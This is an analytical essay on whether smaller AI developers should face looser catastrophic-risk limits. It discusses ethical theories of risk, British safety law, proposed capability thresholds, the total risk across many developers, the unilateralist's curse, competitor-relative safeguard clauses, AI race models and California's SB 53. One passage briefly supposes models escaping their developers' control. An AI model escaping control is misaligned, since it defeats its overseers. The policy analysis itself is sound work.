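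Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it can be permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else, and that this is easiest to justify when the person choosing and the person affected are both vulnerable and have only bad options. A patient with an untreatable disease might be better off with a risky medical model than with nothing. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it releases a model also has only bad options, but most of the people it would endanger don't, so its desperation can't justify the risk to them.

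Buchak's default applies only when nobody knows what people want, but most of the people an AI release endangers are alive and can say what they want. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, summarise evidence from surveys, experiments and economic behaviour that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. Their paper is about AI agents that make choices for their users, but this finding is about people, so it also bears on releases. The evidence supports a limit stricter than the risk-neutral one, though perhaps not the strictest Buchak would allow.

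A regulator can't follow the attitude to risk of each of 100 million people. Tobey Scharding proposed in 2021 that a public risk is justifiable if a person with the average attitude would accept it. Following everyone's attitude can also lead to a worse outcome. Imagine two people who both love gambling. They can take 5.1 units each, or toss a coin, with the winner getting 10 units and the loser nothing. Both prefer the coin toss, although it is certain to give them a smaller total (10 units instead of 10.2) and a less equal division. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and a co-author used conflicts like this in 2021 to argue that public decisions should sometimes use a single attitude for everyone, and that this attitude should be either neutral or averse to risk.

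The developer's own attitude to risk would matter only if people choosing for others were free to use any reasonable attitude. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* finds some support for this view in the work of Luc Bovens, who thinks that a decision-maker may be more cautious than the person affected because the decision-maker will feel responsible if things go badly. But Bovens has in mind someone acting for another person's benefit, as a doctor does. A developer releases a model largely for its own benefit, so its claim to use its own attitude is much weaker than a doctor's, and even a doctor couldn't justify a riskier treatment by saying that the hospital needed the money.

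### What British safety law counts as a cost

British workplace law has applied something close to a single standard for decades, while taking into account the burden of precautions. The law often requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The leading case on this phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, from 1949, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

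The *Edwards* test is stricter than an ordinary cost–benefit test. Suppose protecting a model's weights costs $30 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. An ordinary test would not require the protection. Under *Edwards*, the developer would have to protect the weights unless it could show that a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, does not take Asquith's word "sacrifice" to depend on a company's resources. The word could be read that way, because $30 million is a much bigger sacrifice for a company with $100 million than for one with $10 billion. But HSE guidance tells inspectors to count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, any lost productivity and any temporary shutdown, minus whatever the company gains from the measure. They must not consider whether the company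 can afford it, whether a particular project would still be profitable, or how large or rich the company is.

HSE has no formula for when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but it says a company should have to spend proportionately more as the risk grows. Suppose developers must buy weight security unless it costs more than five times its benefit. If the $30 million system prevents $10 million of expected harm, both developers must buy it, even though it takes 30% of the smaller one's assets. If it prevents only $3 million, neither has to. The test compares the system's cost with its benefit, regardless of the smaller company's ability to pay.

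The same test can still require different things of the two companies. In the earlier example, the smaller developer has 200,000 users and the larger one has 100 million. If a monitoring system costs $5 million a year and stops 95% of misuse, it would prevent $95 million of expected harm a year at the larger company and $190,000 at the smaller one. The larger developer plainly has to buy it. The smaller one probably doesn't, because the cost is 26 times the benefit, and that would still be true if it had $10 billion in the bank.

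HSE also accepts that an old plant may end up with more risk than a new one, because adding a safety measure later can cost more than designing it in. Similarly, removing a dangerous ability during training might cost a developer less than controlling it after millions of people have started using the model. Under HSE's rule, that extra cost would count whatever the company's finances.

HSE says it ignores companies' finances because it must give them "a level playing field". A mine owner who could plead poverty would have an advantage over a rival who had paid for safer roofs. Fairness between competitors is a separate concern from fairness to the people exposed to the risk, but both support a single standard. This strengthens the case for one, since someone who rejects one concern may still accept the other.

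The guidance sets out HSE's own view of the law, and the courts have the final say. Under it, inspectors usually compare what a company does with established good practice for that hazard instead of calculating risks. AI developers have much less established practice, so a regulator applying the *Edwards* test to releases would have to estimate how much harm each safeguard prevents, which is very hard for rare catastrophes.

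### When the law does consider resources

English law sometimes considers what a defendant can afford. In *Goldman v Hargrave*, a 1966 Privy Council appeal from Western Australia, lightning had set fire to a tall tree on the defendant's land. He cut it down but left it to burn out, and when the wind rose the fire spread to his neighbours' properties. The court said that his duty depended on what he personally could do, and that an owner with few resources should have to do less than one with more. It still held him liable, because he could easily have put the fire out with water.

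The Court of Appeal applied the same rule in *Leakey v National Trust* in 1980, after earth from a natural mound on the Trust's land slipped onto the houses below. If fixing the hazard costs money, a court may consider how much the landowner can afford and sometimes how well the neighbours can protect themselves. It considers these only in broad terms, without examining anyone's finances in detail. Lawyers call this a *measured duty of care*.

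The landowner did not create the danger, whereas the Coal Board ran the mine and sent people into it. Lightning struck the tree, and the law required the owner to deal with a problem he had neither caused nor profited from. He also couldn't have avoided the duty by choosing a different line of business. It would be harsh to ruin a poor farmer because lightning happened to strike his tree.

A developer is much more like the Coal Board, because it trains the model, decides to release it and earns money from it. If it can't afford the safeguards, it can hold the model back or release it to fewer people. So *Goldman* and *Leakey* give a poorly funded developer no good reason to ask for a weaker limit.

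A duty that depends on resources would make more sense for someone who finds a danger that another company created. Suppose a university group with little money discovers a way to make a large developer's model dangerous. It seems fair to expect the group to warn the developer, since a warning costs almost nothing, but not to expect it to pay for the repair.

Theft is a harder case. If criminals steal the smaller developer's weights despite good security, the developer created the model but did not cause the theft. A court might reasonably expect it to spend less than a richer company on tracking down the copies. The security required before the theft could still be the same for both.

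#### The egalitarian argument about negligence

Keren-Paz would consider resources even when the defendant created the danger. He argues that negligence law should usually expect more care from the better-off than from the disadvantaged. The standard economic test of negligence, the *Hand formula*, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Keren-Paz agrees that this comparison matters but thinks it leaves out how well each side can bear the cost or harm that falls on it. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent $800,000 of expected harm. The Hand formula wouldn't require the safeguard, but Keren-Paz's approach might if the developer has $10 billion and the people exposed have modest savings.

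His comparison is between the injurer and the victim, and that makes it much less useful to a poor developer than it first appears. The company with $100 million is also far better able to bear a $1 million cost than a family is to bear losing its savings. His argument therefore supports more care from both companies, and more again from the larger one. It could justify less care than usual if the injurer were poor and the victims were rich, but few releases would endanger only rich people. (The argument also has to say whose wealth a company's assets are, a problem that welfare weights have too.)

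Other legal theorists object that liability should depend on what the defendant did, not on who was richer beforehand. Keren-Paz agrees that negligence law should condemn only wrongful conduct, but thinks that whether conduct is wrongful depends partly on how it distributes burdens between the two sides. So, on his view, a poor company could be permitted to omit a precaution that a rich company would be wrong to omit. Someone harmed by the poor company might find this hard to accept.

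One of Keren-Paz's examples suggests a better way to handle a worthwhile release that harms somebody. If a police officer shoots at a gunman and hits a bystander, he thinks the officer may have acted rightly but the public should still compensate the bystander, because the public gained from the shooting. By the same reasoning, the people who benefit from a risky but valuable release should help compensate those it harms, which doesn't require relaxing the developer's safety standard.

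The argument from the people exposed to the risk supports only a minimum standard, so it allows an extra duty for rich developers. HSE's rule doesn't, since under it an inspector can't demand more of a company because it is rich or accept less because it is poor.

### A proposed floor for AI companies

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common minimum standard for AI on more practical grounds. The main companies define dangerous capabilities differently and often use private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether companies with similar stated commitments require similar safeguards. These differences can also lead companies to compete by weakening their safeguards. The proposed standard combines a minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, and any company could set a stricter threshold.

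The trigger for cyberattacks is based on a test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A model crosses the threshold if it completes all the steps at least once within a fixed computing budget. Claude Opus 4.6 never did in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded six times. OpenAI's framework classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable and required extra safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview, the more capable model, triggered no such requirement. This result came from the companies' different rules rather than any difference in their wealth.

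Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. They want this rule to stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter, but it doesn't, because with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To protect against lucky runs, a regulator would have to require at least two successes, or a lower end above a figure such as 1%.

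They don't manage to set a floor for biological weapons. They would multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, from planning to delivery, and estimate how much AI raises the product. But sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened, so there is no record to check the estimates against. No existing test covers the whole process, has been independently validated and is still difficult for the best models. The closest is Anthropic's trials with experts, where the improvement rose from 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. With small samples and no confidence intervals, these differences could easily be noise.

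For AI that automates AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. Anthropic's policy refers to double the usual rate over a year, and OpenAI's refers to five times the rate for "several months". If "several months" means three, the two companies' thresholds are equivalent, because each adds 12 months of progress ((2 − 1) × 12 for Anthropic and (5 − 1) × 3 for OpenAI). Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that between an Anthropic model and Claude Mythos Preview, four and a half months later, the company progressed at 2.7 times its previous rate, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

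Anterola and colleagues would compare each company with its own past, using a trend that ends in 2024, but a start-up founded in 2025 has no such trend. They mention an industry-wide trend as an alternative, which would suit newcomers better. Even then, a start-up that bought a lot of computing power and caught up with its competitors in six months might cross the threshold without having automated anything. They reply that unusually fast progress may justify extra safety measures whatever caused it. That seems more convincing for a leading company than for one that is still behind.

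### One limit, different safeguards

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much expected harm a model would add under different kinds of release. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is

number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

For each type of attack, the calculation subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It then adds up the results and multiplies the total by a figure for how easily attackers can get at the model. That figure is 1 when the general public has access through an interface.

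One estimate of the harm from ransomware against large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10% more. If 60% of the 5,000 extra attempts succeed and each successful one does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year. That figure counts only the extra attempts. The estimate puts the usual success rate at 50%, so if the model also raised it to 60% for the existing 50,000 attempts, it would add another $20 billion a year.

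Their central estimate for a public interface is $67.9 billion a year across all types of attack. The table shows what it would take to keep each kind of release under $1 billion.

| Kind of release | Added expected harm per year | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion | 99.3% |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | 98.5% |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 97.5% |
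| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | None |

Suppose both developers have a model of this kind and face the same limit of $1 billion. If the larger one wants to serve 100 million people, it has to remove 98.5% of the danger through identity checks, monitoring and defences against misuse. If the smaller one sells to a few hundred vetted companies, it is already under the limit and can do without most of those safeguards, but it has to show that its vetting keeps attackers out and that nobody can steal the weights. If it opened the model to everyone, it would need the same 98.5% reduction as the larger company. If it published the weights, it would need a 99.3% reduction and couldn't monitor anyone.

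Under a common limit on risk, a small company can choose a kind of release that it can afford to make safe, so it doesn't have to copy a large company's safety department. The large company could save money in the same way.

These figures are too uncertain for a regulator to use as they stand. Anterola and colleagues describe the access multipliers as their own uncited assumptions. For vetted customers, these run from 0.001 for unskilled attackers to 0.09 for governments, which can more easily pose as legitimate buyers. The baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure for a public interface stays far above $1 billion across that range, so it is fairly robust within the model. The result for vetted customers is much less secure because it depends on how well the vetting works, which nobody has measured. The $1 billion figure in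 California's SB 53 also refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimates add up a year's attacks, most of them small.

The model also gives every public interface the same multiplier, however many users it has. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, which might well depend on the number of users. The other $18.25 billion comes mainly from skilled attackers, who need only one account. Suppose that the estimate describes a company with 100 million users and that high-volume crime falls in proportion. A developer with 200,000 users would then add about $18.3 billion of expected harm a year and need a reduction of about 95% instead of 98.5%. (That assumes criminals don't simply open accounts with the smaller company, as they might if its checks were weaker.)

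## Total risk when several developers release under different standards

A limit on each developer's risk doesn't limit the total, because the public faces every developer's risk at once. Suppose twenty developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Over ten years, it is about 87%.

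To keep the total yearly risk at 1%, a regulator would have to limit each of the twenty developers to about 0.05%. If another twenty developers entered the market under the same limit, the total would double to about 2% even if every developer complied.

A looser limit for small developers can add a lot to the total risk simply because there are many of them. Suppose five of the original twenty developers are large and fifteen are small. If the regulator cuts the limit for the large ones to 0.05% and leaves the small ones at 1%, the total falls only from 18% to 14%. If it does the reverse, the total falls to 5.6%. This assumes that a small developer's model could cause the same catastrophe as a large one's. If the model is too weak for that, its risk is below 1% whatever the limit.

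### Failures with a common cause

Developers' failures are probably correlated, because companies train similar models in similar ways and may miss the same flaws. In the table, each developer's yearly risk stays at about 1%, and only the relationship between failures varies.

| How the twenty developers' failures are related | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
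| Never two in the same year | 20% | 0.2 |
| Independent | 18% | 0.2 |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 10% | 0.2 |
| All fail together or not at all | 1% | 0.2 |

Correlation concentrates failures in fewer, worse years without changing their average number. If each failure does a separate $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $200 million a year in every row. In the last row, that is a 1% chance of losing $20 billion at once. If a single failure would kill everyone, only the chance of at least one failure matters, and correlation lowers that chance.

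Uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these models are all harmless and a 10% chance that they are all dangerous, in which case each developer runs a 10% risk per year. Each developer's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year is 8.8%. A year without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the twenty developers' models are dangerous from 10% to 1.3%.

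Developers can learn from each other's releases, which affects when they release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either release immediately or test first and release later. If their technologies are similar, each firm has a reason to let the other go first and learn from the result. But a head start is most valuable when both technologies turn out to be safe, because a rival with an unsafe technology would have nothing to sell anyway, and similar technologies are more likely to both be safe. They find that greater similarity makes a premature release by both firms more likely, although it can also leave both waiting too long when tests are unreliable. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model, so the result doesn't apply to releases of model weights, which can't be withdrawn.

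### Dividing a fixed total

A regulator could control total risk by fixing the total and dividing it among developers. Campos and colleagues describe a quantitative risk tolerance as a "budget" that a single developer may divide among different capabilities. The developer might, for example, allot more to coding ability, which brings a risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They don't apply the idea across several developers, but since they define risk tolerance as a total for society, somebody has to decide how much of it each company gets.

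Suppose the regulator allows two developers to cause $100 million of expected harm a year between them. The large developer, which has 99% of their combined revenue, could use up to $90 million of this allowance, and the small one up to $40 million. For each dollar of expected harm, the large developer's releases give the public $3 of benefits and earn the company $3 of profit. The small developer's releases give the public $6 and earn the company $1.

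| How the regulator divides the $100 million | Used by the large developer | Used by the small developer | Benefits to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $50 million | $40 million | $390 million |
| Most public benefit per dollar of harm first | $60 million | $40 million | $420 million |
| In proportion to revenue | $90 million | $1 million | $276 million |
| Auction | $90 million | $10 million | $330 million |

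Under equal shares, a large developer could get a larger total share by splitting itself into several companies, unless the regulator counted all its subsidiaries as one. Equal shares also waste $10 million of the allowance here, because the small developer can't use its full $50 million.

Dividing the allowed risk among companies in proportion to their revenue removes the incentive for a company to split, since ten companies with a tenth of the revenue each get the same total as one. But it rewards past sales, and a start-up with no sales gets no allowance.

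Dividing the allowance according to public benefit rewards useful releases, but the regulator would have to rely on the companies' own forecasts, which each company would gain by exaggerating. The regulator would also have to compare very different benefits, such as faster drug discovery and cheaper customer service.

An auction rewards expected profit. The large developer will pay up to $3 for each dollar of expected harm it is allowed to cause, and the small one up to $1, so the large one gets all it can use, even though the small one's releases do more for the public. If both pay the lowest winning bid, the auction raises $100 million for the government, which partly makes up for this. A developer that can't borrow might lose an auction even though its release would be profitable, while one too poor to pay for the harm it causes would bid too much.

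The initial division would matter less if developers could sell their allowances. Starting from equal shares, the small developer would keep $10 million of its allowance and sell $40 million to the large one. The price would be between the $30 million of profit the small developer gives up and the $120 million the large one gains. The large developer would end up with $90 million, as in the auction, but the small developer would receive the payment. A government could help small companies this way without raising total risk, whereas giving them looser limits would raise it. But people might found companies just to collect the allowance.

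All these schemes need someone to measure expected harm. That is feasible for common frauds because there are plenty of cases to count. But no regulator could currently tell whether a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe was 0.05% or 1%. For twenty developers, the total yearly chance would be about 1% in the first case and 18% in the second.

### When one release is enough

For some releases, the number of developers matters even if they all want only what is best for the public. Once one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can copy them, so the other companies' restraint makes little difference. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if each member of a group can take such a step on their own judgment, someone will take it more often than is good for everyone, because the outcome depends on the least cautious judgment.

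Suppose five developers could each publish a similar model, and publication would make the world worse off by 1 unit. None of them knows this. Each makes an estimate of the net benefit of publishing that is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Any one developer has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%, and with twenty developers it would be 97%.

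Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. An auction of risk allowances could likewise give the largest allowance to the company that most overestimates its profits.

The usual remedy is to make each developer give weight to the others' views. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that discourages acting alone in these situations. If the five developers voted and published only with a majority, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to 3%. Requiring unanimity would go too far, because if publication would make the world better off by 1 unit, all five would agree to it only 42% of the time.

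Looser limits for small developers would make the curse worse. If all five developers may publish only when they estimate a benefit of at least 1 unit, the chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful model is 11%. If the regulator lets three small developers publish on any estimate above zero, the chance rises to 43%, even though the two large ones must still meet the 1-unit threshold.

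The argument assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same tests, they would make the same mistakes, and the chance of a wrong decision would be closer to one developer's 16%. The argument also matters less when a company releases a model through an interface, because the company can withdraw it and its rivals' caution still reduces the number of people with access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay defending people who act alone, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Someone who publishes a valuable discovery against the majority's wishes is also acting unilaterally. The argument is most convincing for releases that nobody can reverse and whose worst outcomes are much larger than their benefits.

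### Judging risk against a competitor's model

Once one developer has released a dangerous model, others may ask whether their own safeguards still achieve anything. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London non-profit GovAI, examines how companies answer this question. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

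| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival lacked comparable ones and its own change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
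| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security levels if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. |
| Meta | A model would reach the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It would consider what a model adds to available tools, including models with published weights. |
| Amazon | It would consider what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

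Anthropic gradually widened the exception in this policy before replacing the policy altogether. The 2023 exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and it required Anthropic to consult governments.

The best defence of these clauses is that a safeguard is worth only the harm it prevents. Suppose a competitor has published the weights of a model that helps criminals write malware. A second developer has an equally capable model behind an interface and spends $5 million a year on filters that block the same requests. If every criminal can use the published model, the filters prevent nothing and hinder legitimate security researchers. The developer could do more good by spending the money on a danger it can still reduce. This reasoning is compatible with a common standard such as HSE's.

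But to use this defence, a developer has to know things it will struggle to establish: how capable its competitor's model is, how good the competitor's safeguards are, and how total risk would change if it weakened its own. Williams and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stronger protection. A company probably knows even less about a rival's model. Competitors may also exaggerate what their models can do or keep some safeguards secret, and either would lead a company to underestimate the risk of relaxing its own safeguards.

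Even with perfect information, total misuse stays constant only if criminals know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack, but only 70 know about the unprotected model and have the skill to run it. If 10% of those who get help succeed, there are 7 successful attacks. If a well-known company then drops its safeguards too, all 100 get help and 10 succeed. If combining the models also raises the success rate to 12%, 12 succeed.

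The total risk of accidents is even less likely to stay constant. If a model gives harmful medical or mental-health advice, every additional user adds risk, whatever other companies are doing. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

A deeper objection is that each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and criminals will use whichever is unprotected. There are 100 attacks a year if neither company or only one adds safeguards, and 5 if both do. While neither has safeguards, each company can truthfully say that adding them would make no difference, although safeguards on both models would prevent 95 attacks a year. This reasoning may be correct for a company that can't influence its rival, but it doesn't work as a rule for a regulator,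 who can require both companies to act.

Courts have faced a similar argument over asbestos. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

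Small increases can also add up. Suppose six companies each consider a 5% rise in total risk too small to matter, and each causes such a rise twice a year. After a year, total risk is 80% higher, though no company has taken a step it considered important. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would keep it from becoming the least protective company, but it could still end up only slightly more protective than the one that is.

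Other industries usually compare a new system with a safer baseline than the weakest competitor. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An airline couldn't persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a rival had more crashes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, appears to let developers compare themselves with openly available models when deciding how well to protect their own against theft. This is a sensible use of marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. That reasoning doesn't justify letting the weakest competitor set the limit for every kind of harm.

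### What race models predict

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how competitors respond to one another's choices about safety. These models show what would follow from certain assumptions about developers, not what developers have been observed to do.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states, not companies, racing for a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone involved, and ask when the state that is behind will cut corners. If it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If it is fairly close and the two are bitter rivals, it will risk using an unsafe version to get ahead, so helping it catch up would make both sides safer. They also find that making a technology safer can partly or wholly backfire when nobody is yet using its riskiest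 forms, because competitors respond by taking more risk.

If companies behave in the same way, a small developer far behind the leaders would be less dangerous than one just behind them. But a developer with few resources isn't necessarily behind, and most companies probably see a rival's success as less of a disaster than a state might.

A government might want to help a weaker developer so that it doesn't have to take risks. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine this with a model in which competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

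s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is its performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Performance is itself B × Y^β, where Y is the computing power spent on it.

If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). Suppose a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If it doubles its computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before, that chance rises to 91.5% when θ is 0.5 but falls to 86.4% when θ is 2. More resources can therefore make a developer safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly safety gets harder. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical competitors, more expensive computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than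 α/β, which is 1 in this example.

The paper then compares subsidies for competitors with different abilities. In one set of examples, one competitor is twice as productive at improving performance, and a subsidy halves the recipient's price for computing power. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidising the stronger competitor is better than subsidising the weaker one, because the stronger competitor gets a bigger lead and can afford to spend more on safety. Subsidising the weaker one makes the race closer and puts pressure on both. When θ is highest, the best policy is no subsidy.

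If safety gets only slightly harder, whether it is better to help the weaker or the stronger developer depends on who can cause a disaster. When every competitor can cause one independently, helping the weaker developer is better, because otherwise it skimps on safety to keep up. When only the winner can cause one, helping the stronger developer is usually still better.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete seriously. But a smaller subsidy to the same competitor can increase the risk. Helping a competitor that is only slightly more worried about safety than its rival can also increase the risk, because the rival cuts corners in response. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of parameter values, and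 they don't claim to have proved them. In the model, the prize for winning is fixed and competitors can't enter or leave the race.

A looser safety limit would be a worse way to help a weak developer than a subsidy. Both lower its costs and bring it closer to the leader, but the developer can spend a subsidy on safety, while a looser limit saves it money only if it takes less care.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects risk. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed human abilities at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

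They also find a critical number of firms above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As an invented example, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 50 units, and otherwise earns the first firm to build it 100. That firm's expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. Every other firm's is −40, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm would stop everyone from building AGI if it could, but if somebody is going to build it anyway, each would rather be first. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending heavily on it.

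In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe more likely when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below that number firms may use the extra resources to become safer as well as faster, which reduces the risk. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. A cautious, publicly funded developer could also help by giving private firms a reason to slow down.

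Looser limits for small developers would tend to bring more firms into the race, because they make it cheaper to join. But having fewer firms also has drawbacks beyond its effect on the race, such as higher prices for users and more power for the companies that remain. And if all the remaining firms relied on the same methods, one undetected flaw could affect them all.

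## Revenue, compute and company size in AI laws

Existing AI laws go easier on small developers. Economists call this *regulatory tiering*, and the usual case for it is that much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. If writing a safety framework, assessing models and hiring an auditor cost $5 million a year, that is 12.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. Some small companies would leave the market or never enter it, and customers would have fewer suppliers.

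Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, analysed when lighter rules for small firms make economic sense. This depends on how much a duty costs a company compared with the harm it prevents there. Suppose the $5 million package halves the expected harm from a developer's releases. It is worth imposing on a developer that causes $300 million of expected harm a year, because it prevents $150 million, but not on one that causes $4 million, because it prevents only $2 million. Like HSE's test for safety measures, this comparison ignores whether the company can afford the duty.

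An exemption based on size works if small companies do little harm. In *Small Is Not Beautiful*, Pierce (1998) opposed special treatment for small firms partly because they often do more harm relative to their size than large firms. AI could make this problem worse, because a small company with a very capable model might do as much damage as a large one.

Suppose there are twenty small developers. Nineteen cause $2 million of expected harm a year each, and one causes $400 million. Imposing the package on all twenty would cost $100 million and prevent $219 million of harm, so it would be better than exempting them all. But imposing it only on the dangerous developer would cost $5 million and prevent $200 million of harm. Even if a regulator had to spend $100,000 testing each company's model to find that developer, this would be by far the best of the three policies.

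Exemptions also have drawbacks, which *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) discusses. Someone has to determine who qualifies, and companies may stay small to qualify. If the $5 million package applies above $500 million in revenue and profits are 20% of revenue, a developer with $499 million would have to reach about $524 million before the extra profit covered the extra cost. A slow-growing company might be tempted to stay below the threshold, but a start-up whose revenue triples every year would pass through that range in about two weeks.

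A threshold for computing power is easier to avoid, because a developer chooses how much to use before it starts training. A developer that planned to exceed the threshold by 5% could shorten its training run slightly and lose very little capability.

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs concern other parts of the law. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies, in research funded by the European Commission, put the cost of a new quality-management system for high-risk AI at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used this research to claim that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. The researchers replied that this was exaggerated, partly because many companies already have such a system.

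These figures cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, not the cost of managing catastrophic risk. But training a leading model from scratch is already expensive. If the training run costs $100 million, a $5 million compliance package adds only 5%. The same package is a much bigger burden for a company that builds a capable model cheaply, for instance by training it on the outputs of another company's model.

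### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 sets one threshold for compute and another for revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as multiplications. It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

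The revenue figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich company can't avoid the duties by training models through a subsidiary that earns little. But because the figure is for the previous year, a start-up that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
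| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Allow safety staff to report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | No | Yes |
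| Face fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row shows that a smaller developer must report an incident in which its model kills someone but, surprisingly, the law sets no fine for failing to report it. Safety staff who suffer retaliation can still sue, and the law leaves other legal duties in place.

The fine is also small for the companies that do face it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that in less than an hour, though fines for several violations could add up.

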